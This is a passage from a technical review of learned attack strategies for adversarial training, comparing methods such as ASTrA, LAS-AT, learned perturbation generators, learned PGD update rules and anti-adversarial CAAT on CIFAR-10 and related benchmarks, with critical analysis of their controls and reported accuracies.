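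Chance may have played a part. The reward is probably positive most of the time, since attacked views are harder to match than clean ones, so nearly every draw makes the sampled option more likely to be drawn again. A few draws early in training could therefore decide which budgets the strategy network ends up using. The pseudocode also seems to compute one reward for the whole batch. If so, the network would have difficulty learning which budget suits which image.

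### How much the learned attack adds

Chhipa and colleagues tested the pretrained encoders in three ways. In the first two, they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using either clean or attacked images. In the third, they trained the whole network adversarially. The table gives percentage accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Pretraining | Linear classifier, clean images | Linear classifier, attacked images | Whole network |
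|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.27 |
| DeACL | 45.31 | – | 50.39 |
| DYNACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 |
| DYNACL-AIR | 45.17 | 46.01 | 50.60 |
| ASTrA | 46.40 | 46.54 | 50.84 |

ASTrA leads ACL by 8.8 points with a linear classifier trained on clean images, but by only 1.6 points when the whole network is fine-tuned. A linear classifier has to use the features as they are, while full fine-tuning can repair many of their weaknesses.

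Newer methods had already closed most of the gap using fixed attacks. DeACL pretrains an encoder normally and then transfers its features to a robust one, while DYNACL changes the strength of the random crops and colour changes during training. ASTrA improves on the best of these methods by 1.1 points with a linear classifier trained on clean images, 0.5 with one trained on attacked images, and 0.2 after full fine-tuning. The last two gains are no larger than the sampling error of a single result.

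The accuracies against PGD-20 are harder to trust. ASTrA scores 54.02% with a classifier trained on clean images and only 47.62% with one trained on attacked images, although training on attacked images should help. The two accuracies against AutoAttack are almost equal. Perhaps the PGD-20 settings differed between the two tests.

To separate the effects of the mixed loss and the learned attack, Chhipa and colleagues pretrained networks with only one of the two and then fine-tuned the whole network. The results are again percentage accuracies against AutoAttack. STL-10 is a dataset with ten classes and many unlabelled images, and ImageNet-100 contains 100 of the ImageNet classes.

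| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 49.27 | 23.63 | 34.85 | 9.24 |
| Mixed loss, fixed attack | 50.04 | 24.96 | 47.05 | 10.48 |
| Learned attack only | 50.58 | 25.42 | 48.40 | 11.02 |
| Both | 50.84 | 26.10 | 49.65 | 11.21 |

On CIFAR-10, the learned attack alone is 1.3 points better than ACL. But the ACL network seems to come from older work, since its clean and PGD accuracies exactly match those Jiang and colleagues published in 2020. ASTrA also uses a larger projector, which improved accuracy in its own tests. Comparing the second and fourth rows is fairer, because both presumably have the larger projector and the mixed loss. In that comparison, the learned attack adds 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100, 2.6 on STL-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet-100.

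The STL-10 results are another reason to distrust the ACL row. Adding the mixed loss seems to gain 12 points on STL-10, compared with about one point on every other dataset, so something else probably changed as well. All the networks are weak on ImageNet-100, where the best has a clean accuracy of only 23%.

The learned attack also helped when added to other contrastive methods. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of RoCL, an earlier method, from 47.88% to 49.10%, and that of DYNACL from 50.54% to 51.92%. The improved DYNACL result is higher than ASTrA's own. When at most half of the CIFAR-10 images had labels, ASTrA beat ACL by 0.7 to 2.6 points. A gain of roughly one point after fine-tuning is similar to LAS-AT's gain over good baselines in training with labels.

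When pretraining was extended from 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, ACL's clean accuracy fell from 82.19% to 76.29%, while ASTrA's reached 83.72%. This suggests that ASTrA preserves clean accuracy better during long pretraining. Chhipa and colleagues also claim, based on these runs, that ASTrA prevents robust overfitting. But ACL's AutoAttack accuracy rose slightly, from 49.27% to 49.61%, so ACL had no robust overfitting for ASTrA to prevent.

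### The random and scheduled controls

Unlike the LAS-AT experiments, those for ASTrA include a control that gives each image a random budget, as well as one that changes the budget on a fixed schedule. With a linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the accuracies against AutoAttack were:

| Attack during pretraining | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Fixed (ACL) | 37.65 |
| Random budgets | 38.21 |
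| Scheduled budgets | 38.40 |
| Full ASTrA | 46.40 |

Chhipa and colleagues conclude from this that an adaptive strategy is necessary. However, the two controls are versions of ACL with a different attack, while the last row is the full method, which also includes the mixed loss and the larger projector. The eight-point gap therefore reflects those two changes as well as the learning. The random control also varies only the budget, whereas ASTrA varies the step size and iteration count too.

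A proper control would be the full method with random strategies in place of the strategy network. Chhipa and colleagues don't report one, and they give results for the mixed loss alone only after full fine-tuning. In that setting, the difference between a fixed and a learned attack is 0.8 points, and a random attack might account for some of it.

The closest substitute is a run in which the strategy network learned very slowly. With the strategy network's learning rate cut from 0.1 to 0.001, the fully fine-tuned network scored 47.65% on CIFAR-10, 2.4 points lower than a network trained with the mixed loss and a fixed attack. If the strategies stayed nearly random in that run, then random strategies lower the score and learning reverses the drop. This is some evidence that learning matters in ASTrA, but it comes from a single run, and nobody has reported how far the strategies moved from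 their starting point.

### New settings in place of the old ones

The results of *ASTrA* depend heavily on the settings of the strategy network, although the abstract describes adaptive attacks without additional hyperparameters (settings that a person has to choose). In the runs below, Chhipa and colleagues changed one list of options at a time and tested the features with a linear classifier, as before.

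| Options changed | New options | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.40 |
| Budget | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 38.10 |
| Budget | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 40.18 |
| Budget | 3 to 15 in steps of 0.5 | 44.88 |
| Step size | 1, 3, 5 | 37.90 |
| Step size | 1 to 6 in steps of 0.5 | 45.02 |
| Iterations | 3, 7, 11, 14 | 38.20 |
| Iterations | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 39.80 |

Shortening any one of the lists removed most of ASTrA's advantage over ACL. The paper's explanation is that coarse options prevent the strategy network from finding the most effective attacks, but that doesn't fit the run with seven budgets. Its list includes 7, 11 and 13, the three budgets that the main run settled on, yet its accuracy was 6.2 points lower. Either the method is extremely sensitive to its options, or the runs with shortened lists differed from the main run in some other way. The second is plausible, because Chhipa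 and colleagues describe those runs as earlier experiments.

Finer options also lowered accuracy, but pretraining for 2,000 epochs brought it back to 46.34% for the budget and 46.37% for the step size. A longer list of options takes longer to explore, so using one also meant doubling the length of the run.

The strategy network's learning rate and update frequency affect robustness even after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 47.65% with a learning rate of 0.001, 49.36% with 0.01, 50.84% with 0.1 and 50.20% with 0.5. Updating the strategy network every batch gave 47.70%, while updating it every 5, 10, 20 or 50 batches gave 50.34%, 50.84%, 50.50% and 50.45%, respectively. The lowest learning rate and the most frequent updates each left accuracy more than 1.5 points below that of ACL, which has no strategy network to tune. On STL-10, the same two settings did slightly worse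 than the mixed loss with a fixed attack.

Chhipa and colleagues suggest that updating the strategy network very often makes it react to short-term changes in the target network and leaves the target network too little time to adapt to any one mixture of attacks. LAS-AT's accuracy, however, barely depended on the interval between updates.

ASTrA replaces a single budget, step size and iteration count with a list of options for each. Someone has to choose those lists, along with a learning rate, an update interval and a design for the strategy network. A poor learning rate lowered the CIFAR-10 result by 3.2 points, four times the gain from adding the learned attack to the mixed loss. But the new settings may need tuning only once. Chhipa and colleagues chose the lists on CIFAR-10 and reused them on STL-10 and ImageNet-100, although they acknowledge having no principled way to select the ranges.

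Pretraining on one H100 GPU took 23.4 hours with ASTrA and 20.5 with ACL. This 14% increase is smaller than the 40% that LAS-PGD-AT adds to PGD-AT. ASTrA saves time by skipping the trial update and the second attack. Replacing the ResNet-18 strategy network with a five-layer one cut pretraining to 21.1 hours and lowered accuracy with the linear classifier from 46.40% to 45.22%.

Even so, the increase is surprisingly small. Jiang and colleagues used five PGD steps in pretraining, while ASTrA would average 8.5 if it sampled evenly from its list of iteration counts, and the attack accounts for much of the computation. The ACL run may have used more than five steps, or preparing the augmented views may have taken much of the time in both runs.

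### Reinforcement learning and language models

Few researchers have tried learning the attack strength for other kinds of model. The closest example is from reinforcement learning. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict an agent's total future reward under attacks of different sizes. In each situation, their method finds the largest attack that preserves a chosen share of the gap between the reward without an attack and the reward under the worst one. If these rewards are 1,000 and 200 and the share is 60%, the agent must still be able to earn 680. The method then draws the actual attack size at random, usually below this limit. On a simulated running robot, agents trained this way earned more than agents trained with uniformly random attack sizes, both without an attack and at every attack size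 tested. LAS-AT lacks this kind of comparison with random attack strengths. But the main result covers one robot with three training runs per setting, and the attacks altered only what the agent observed. A person must also choose the share and the maximum attack size.

Other recent work adapts the attack less or not at all. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains drones against attacks that grow in stages, and stops once a further increase barely changes the errors in the predicted reward. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* found that the attacker settings that work best against one agent often fail against another. This supports adapting the attack, but the paper's own training method raises the attack budget gradually on a schedule. For language models, there seems to be hardly any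 work on learned attack strength. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained GPT-2 against ten-step PGD on its word embeddings, with three attack sizes set by hand. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to examples with a high adversarial loss, which changes how much the model learns from an attack but not how strong the attack is. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models that process images and text, comes somewhat closer because it selects adversarial examples by difficulty. Training on only the hardest examples lowered accuracy on one visual test by more than four points, so the strongest attack is not always the best one to train on for these models either.

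## What else about the attack can be learned?

LAS-AT and ASTrA learn three settings of PGD, but PGD still searches for the perturbation. Other researchers have trained a network to output the perturbation, pick the starting point, or replace the rule that moves each pixel. One group also trained a network to choose whether the attack should make an image harder or easier to classify.

The available training methods depend on which part of the attack is learned. Perturbations are continuous, so ordinary backpropagation can train a network that outputs them. A network that chooses between discrete options has to be trained with REINFORCE or a continuous approximation of the choice.

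### A network that outputs the perturbation

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, replaced PGD with a small convolutional network. (They are not the group that developed adversarial contrastive learning.) Their attacker network $h_\phi$, with weights φ, takes an image and the gradient of the loss at that image, and outputs

$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh\Big(h_\phi\big(x,\nabla_xL(f_w(x),y)\big)\Big).$$

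Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation never exceeds the budget. The attacker network and the target network train together on the same loss, $L(f_w(x+\delta),y)$, which the first raises and the second lowers. The chain rule gives the attacker's gradient directly:

$$\nabla_\phi L=\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\phi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'}L\big(f_w(x'),y\big),\qquad x'=x+\delta.$$

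The target network's gradient with respect to each pixel shows how to change that pixel of the perturbation, whereas REINFORCE would use a single reward for all of them.

Jiang and colleagues tested three versions of the attacker. The simplest takes only the image as input, and the second also takes the gradient. The third runs the second twice with the same weights, computing a new gradient after the first perturbation. It then adds the two outputs and clips the sum to the budget. Backpropagation has to run through both steps, and they stopped at two because each extra step adds more computation.

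The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with WideResNet-34-10 and a budget of about 8. Accuracies are percentages, and the times are for one GPU.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | – | 1,311 |
| Learned, image only | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | – | 294 |
| Learned, image and gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 53.50 | 618 |
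| Learned, two steps | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 57.07 | 805 |

Training against the image-only attacker produced a network with high clean accuracy and no robustness. The attacker outputs one perturbation per image with no information about the target network's current weaknesses, so the target network presumably learned to resist only those perturbations. Jiang and colleagues also found this version very unstable to train.

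With the gradient as an input, the learned attacker beat the PGD baseline and took 39% to 53% less time per epoch. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where the two-step version raised accuracy against PGD-100 from 22.06% to 29.75% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

The saving in time is more convincing than the accuracy gains, because the baselines are weak. The CIFAR-10 accuracies for PGD date from 2017, and well-tuned PGD-AT beats every network in the table against PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, the PGD-AT baseline of Jia and colleagues did better against AutoAttack than the one Jiang and colleagues trained did against PGD-100, which is an easier test. Jiang and colleagues used a low weight decay of 0.0002 and do not mention early stopping, so their CIFAR-100 baseline was probably weakened by the low weight decay and a lack of early stopping.

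The learned attackers were also strong for the amount of computation they used. The two-step attacker lowered its target network's accuracy to 52.71% using two gradients, while PGD-20 lowered it only to 54.32% using 20. However, the attacker had an advantage because it had trained against that particular network.

Jiang and colleagues got more worrying results with a second attacker architecture, which needs less computation and works partly on a shrunken copy of the image. With one step, PGD-20 accuracy was 53.02%, slightly higher than with the larger attacker, but CW accuracy dropped from 53.50% to 42.72%. With two steps, clean accuracy fell to 75.36% and CW accuracy to 40.82%. The quality of the defence thus depends on the design of the attacker network, and testing with PGD alone can miss a loss of robustness.

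They also used the attacker in adversarial interpolation training, which perturbs an image according to how similar its features are to those of another image, and also changes its label. Accuracy against a 100-step CW attack rose from 61.69% to 73.46%, which is almost the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, and that network needed a huge set of synthetic images. There was no test against AutoAttack, so the most likely explanation for the high accuracy is that the attacks fail because the gradients are misleading.

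### A learned starting point for a one-step attack

A generator can also supply just the starting point of the attack. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia et al., 2022), from the group behind LAS-AT, trains such a generator together with the target network. The generator takes the image and its gradient and outputs a starting point within the budget. The attack then takes one signed gradient step from there.

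The starting point matters a great deal when the attack takes only one step. Suppose the budget and the step size are both 8. From the original image, one step moves a pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range. But if a random start has already raised the pixel by 8 and the gradient is negative, the same step only returns it to its original brightness. A good start moves most pixels in the direction that helps the attack.

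This design should be safer than a pure generator because the last step always uses the target network's current gradient. It is less useful for ordinary PGD-AT, since ten steps of size 2 can move a pixel across its whole allowed range from any starting point.

### A learned update rule

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, kept PGD's loop of computing a gradient, moving the input and clipping the result, but learned only the move. They first tested whether better moves help, using a small network on MNIST and an attack that chose each step size by starting with a large value and halving it until the loss rose enough. Training with this attack raised accuracy against ordinary PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%, and accuracy against the improved attack from 86.09% to 88.00%. But the repeated loss calculations made this attack too slow for regular use.

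Their replacement is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Every pixel has its own memory $m$ of ten numbers, and all pixels share the same weights. If $g_t$ is a pixel's gradient at step $t$, the update is

$$m_{t+1}=\tanh(u\,g_t+Vm_t),\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\tanh(r^{\top}m_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $u$ and $r$ contain ten weights each and $V$ contains 100, for a total of 120. (The printed formula computes the move from the old memory, which starts at zero. The first step would then do nothing, so this is probably a misprint.)

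PGD is roughly a special case of the learned attack. If $V$ is zero and $u$ is very large, every entry of the memory is close to 1 or −1, matching the gradient's sign, and suitable values of $r$ turn these entries into steps of a fixed size. Other values of $V$ let the attack take longer steps at pixels whose gradient keeps its sign and shorter steps at pixels where it flips. Xiong and Hsieh left out constant terms so that a pixel doesn't change when its gradient and memory are both zero.

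The drawback is that the rule depends on the size of the gradient. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so tiny gradients produce tiny moves unless the weights are large enough to compensate. PGD avoids this by using only the gradient's sign. A very confident target network can have tiny gradients, so it could stall the learned attack before it stalls PGD.

To train the update rule, the algorithm runs all ten steps and maximises

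$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}t\,L\big(f_w(x^t),y\big).$$

The last step gets ten of the 55 units of weight. The earlier steps share the other 45, which favours attacks that make progress quickly. Backpropagation runs through all ten steps. Training a learned optimiser on only a few steps of a longer run can bias it, as Wu and colleagues found for learning rates, but here the ten steps are the entire attack.

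The table shows results for a wide network on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 8. Each figure is a percentage, the lowest of five runs. L2LDA is an earlier method that builds up a perturbation by applying a convolutional generator repeatedly.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.28 | 46.64 | 45.13 | 46.64 |
| PGD-AT, learned update | 85.92 | 47.62 | 45.98 | 47.26 |
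| TRADES | 85.89 | 54.28 | 52.68 | 53.68 |
| TRADES, learned update | 84.21 | 56.35 | 55.68 | 54.11 |
| L2LDA | 85.30 | 45.47 | 44.35 | 44.19 |

The learned update improved robust accuracy against every attack, though by less than a point for PGD-AT. For TRADES, the gain was 3.0 points against PGD-100 but only 0.4 against CW, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. With VGG-16, an older architecture, PGD-AT gained 2.1 points against PGD-100 and 1.4 against CW. These baselines are weak, since the PGD-AT network is about ten points below a well-tuned one against PGD-100. Xiong and Hsieh did not use AutoAttack.

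The learned rule found adversarial examples in fewer steps than PGD. Against a VGG-16 trained with PGD-AT, PGD-10 left 42.32% accuracy and PGD-100 left 40.75%. Ten learned steps left 41.07%, about 80% of the way from the PGD-10 result to the PGD-100 result. Forty learned steps, four times as many as in training, left 40.70%.

This efficiency did not make training faster. An epoch with VGG-16 took 269 seconds, compared with 122 for PGD-AT, because training the update rule requires backpropagation through the attack. L2LDA, which has about 500,000 attacker weights, took 1,972 seconds. Its robust accuracy was also lower than PGD-AT's on both architectures, by 6.5 points against PGD-100 with VGG-16. Xiong and Hsieh ran the original L2LDA code with the recommended settings, so this is fairly good evidence that training against a large generator can work less well than training against plain PGD.

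### Making some images easier

All these methods assume that the attack should raise the loss on every image. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2023), in *Adversarial Training with Anti-adversaries*, dropped that assumption. An anti-adversary is an image changed, within a budget, so as to lower the loss:

$$x_{\text{anti}}=x+\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big).$$

Anti-adversaries are most clearly useful when labels are wrong. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", an adversarial perturbation makes the network even less likely to classify it as a dog, yet the network is still trained on that label. An anti-adversarial perturbation makes "dog" more likely, so the wrong label does less damage.

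Anti-adversaries can also help a class that is rare or difficult. Suppose images have one feature, two classes are centred at −10 and 10, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the centres of its training images. Moving both classes 2 towards the boundary leaves the boundary at 0. Moving the left class 2 away from the boundary and the right class 2 towards it puts the centres at −12 and 8 and the boundary at −2, which gives the right class more room. Zhou and colleagues prove for several simple two-class models that combining the two directions can narrow the gap between the classes' error rates.

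The price appears in a first-order approximation. If $g$ is the pixel gradient, the highest and lowest losses in the box are about

$$L(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_1\quad\text{and}\quad L(x)-\varepsilon\|g\|_1.$$

Training on adversaries therefore penalises large gradients, while training on anti-adversaries encourages them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that using anti-adversaries can make the network less robust around the images they are applied to, so the method has to choose those images well.

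A small strategy network makes the choice from six numbers: the image's loss, its margin, the size of the loss gradient at the logits, the uncertainty of the prediction, the class's share of the data, and the class's average loss. These numbers let the choice respond as soon as the target network changes, which LAS-AT's image-only input does not. The training objective also includes constraints that keep each class's error close to the average.

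### Meta-gradients compared with REINFORCE

Zhou and colleagues trained this strategy network in two ways. The first, Meta-CAAT, makes the choice continuous. It builds both an adversary and an anti-adversary for image $i$ and gives their losses, $\ell_i^+$ and $\ell_i^-$, the weights $\alpha_i$ and $1-\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is usually near 0 or 1. A trial update with step size λ on a batch of $n$ images gives

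$$\hat w=w-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\big[\alpha_i\nabla_w\ell_i^++(1-\alpha_i)\nabla_w\ell_i^-\big].$$

The algorithm then measures the loss $L_{\text{meta}}$ of the updated network on a small held-out set with clean labels. Differentiating through the trial update, with the weights inside $L_{\text{meta}}$ held fixed, gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{meta}}(\hat w)}{\partial\alpha_i}=-\frac{\lambda}{n}\big(\nabla_w\ell_i^+-\nabla_w\ell_i^-\big)^{\top}\nabla L_{\text{meta}}(\hat w).$$

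An image's adversary gets more weight if its training gradient agrees better with the held-out gradient than the anti-adversary's does. This agreement is measured by the same kind of gradient product that Ren and colleagues used to weight training images.

The second solver, Reinforce-CAAT, samples a direction and a budget from 3 to 15 and updates the strategy network with REINFORCE. It doesn't need a trial update or a held-out set.

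**Bias.** The meta-gradient is exact for the continuous weights, but it accounts for only one update ahead. It also shrinks as $\alpha_i$ approaches 0 or 1, because the derivative of a two-way softmax contains the factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$, which is under 0.01 at $\alpha_i=0.99$. REINFORCE is unbiased for its expected reward, but that reward is the current loss, not the effect of training. The reward is positive for adversaries and negative for anti-adversaries, so it would favour adversaries for every image if one softmax chose between the two directions.

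The printed meta-objective has the opposite flaw. It also applies the strategy network's weights to the held-out losses, so the network could lower the total by assigning anti-adversaries to all held-out images. Neither collapse seems to have happened completely. Hard CIFAR-10 classes received more adversaries than easy ones, and under Reinforce-CAAT, images with smaller margins received smaller budgets, which is the kind of evidence LAS-AT lacks.

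REINFORCE gives a noisier gradient than the meta-gradient because it uses the reward of one sampled option, while the meta-gradient compares both directions for every image in the batch. Reinforce-CAAT also has no baseline. Its reward for an adversary is the clean loss plus a weight times the difference between the clean and attacked outputs, and on CIFAR-10 that weight is only 0.005, which makes the noise much worse. Suppose the clean loss is 0.5 and two equally likely budgets produce differences of 1.5 and 2.0, so the rewards are 0.5075 and 0.5100. Because nearly all of the reward is common to both budgets, REINFORCE would need about 166,000 draws to bring the standard error down to the size of the average gradient. Subtracting the clean loss from the reward would remove most of this noise.

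Meta-CAAT has to store the computations of the trial update so that it can differentiate through them, and it attacks each training image in both directions. REINFORCE only has to differentiate the small strategy network. Zhou and colleagues do not report memory use, training times or gradient variances, so the size of these differences is unknown.

Meta-CAAT learns only the direction, and a fixed formula sets the budget. The loss does have a usable derivative with respect to ε, because if a pixel ends at the edge of its range, raising ε by a small amount moves the pixel by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say that the gradient cannot pass through the attack to the budget. The iteration count, by contrast, does need REINFORCE or something similar.

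Meta-CAAT needs a held-out set with reliable labels. The set used here has 300 images per class, or 3,000 for CIFAR-10. This requirement is easy to meet when most labels are good, but it may be hard to meet when they are not, which is also when the set helps most.

The table gives robust accuracy as a percentage. The first six rows use PGD-10 and PreAct-ResNet18, a small network. Here, Meta-CAAT sets its budgets from the size of each image's gradient. In the imbalanced datasets, the largest class has 10 or 100 times as many images as the smallest.

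| Test | PGD-AT | TRADES | Meta-CAAT | Reinforce-CAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| SVHN | 53.6 | 57.0 | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% of labels flipped | 47.2 | 62.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels random | 49.3 | 47.7 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-10, imbalance of 10 | 37.1 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, imbalance of 100 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
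| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 44.3 | 50.7 | 60.5 | 61.5 |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack | 37.5 | 40.2 | 49.9 | 49.7 |

REINFORCE did as well as the meta-gradient or slightly better on standard CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the meta-gradient did better when labels were bad or classes were unequal in size. The held-out set probably explains the meta-gradient's advantage, because it gives Meta-CAAT clean, balanced data that Reinforce-CAAT does not use for its updates. The comparison therefore reflects differences in data as well as in the solver.

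Zhou and colleagues tested a hand-written rule that serves as a useful control. With an imbalance of 10, the rule made images from large classes easier and images from small classes harder, always with a budget of 8. Robust accuracy was 59.4%, seven points above TRADES but 8 to 11 points below the learned versions. If these figures are right, learning the direction adds much more than a fixed rule does.

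But the figures are hard to believe. A ResNet-18 with 71% accuracy against PGD-10 would be about 17 points better than the one Pang and colleagues trained. The AutoAttack result of 61.5% would beat the best RobustBench network trained without additional data by more than three points. TRADES supposedly gained 12 points of robustness when a fifth of the labels were made wrong. And a version of TRADES with less weight on robustness has 42.3% accuracy against PGD-10 and 50.1% against AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. The networks in those two tests must differ in some way that the paper does not describe.

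The weight of 0.005 is also puzzling because, if it works as the formula states, Reinforce-CAAT trains almost entirely on clean images and anti-adversaries, which should give very little robustness. An independent AutoAttack evaluation would help check how robust the trained networks are.

Zhou and colleagues cite LAS-AT but do not compare their method with it. On CIFAR-10, Reinforce-CAAT's AutoAttack accuracy is 11.7 points higher than that of LAS-PGD-AT with ResNet-18, but the training settings differ and the architecture used for the CAAT figure is unclear.

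### Should a network learn the search or its settings?

The generator and the learned update rule are meant to solve the usual inner problem better or faster, while learned budgets and directions change the problem. A better search gains little against a well-trained network, as the small effect of extra PGD iterations on the tuned baselines showed. A learned search is therefore more promising for saving time than for adding robustness.

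| Method | What it learns | How the signal reaches it | Time compared with PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step generator | Perturbation | Backpropagation through two steps | 39% less |
| Learned update rule | Move for each pixel | Backpropagation through ten steps | 120% more |
| Meta-CAAT | Direction | Gradient through a trial update | Not reported |
| Reinforce-CAAT | Direction and budget | REINFORCE | Not reported |
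| LAS-PGD-AT | Budget, step size, iterations | REINFORCE | 40% more |

A generator's main danger is that its perturbations become weak or narrow. The target network then learns to resist those perturbations but remains vulnerable to PGD, as happened with the image-only attacker. LAS-AT's strategy network also takes only the image as input, yet its target networks are robust because PGD still computes fresh gradients at every step, even when the strategy network outputs a bad budget.

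Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that giving the generator the gradient greatly reduces the danger, but L2LDA and their less computationally demanding attacker show that some danger remains. The learned update rule is a reasonable compromise. It computes a gradient at every step, has only 120 weights, and can imitate PGD if it finds nothing better. Its weakness is the training time.

LAS-AT learns only the attack's settings, so it cannot give different pixels different step sizes or use earlier gradients. It also cannot replace the cross-entropy loss, so it fails as PGD does when that loss has almost no gradient. The line-search test by Xiong and Hsieh suggests that even adjusting the step size during an attack can help, but LAS-AT fixes the step size before the attack begins.

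More recent work, such as ASTrA and the reinforcement learning method of Schott and colleagues, has mostly continued to learn the attack's settings. This looks like the safer choice for robustness, since LAS-AT's gains held up under AutoAttack and neither the generator nor the learned update rule has been tested against it. For faster training, the generator that takes gradients as input is worth trying again, with early stopping, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a final evaluation with AutoAttack.
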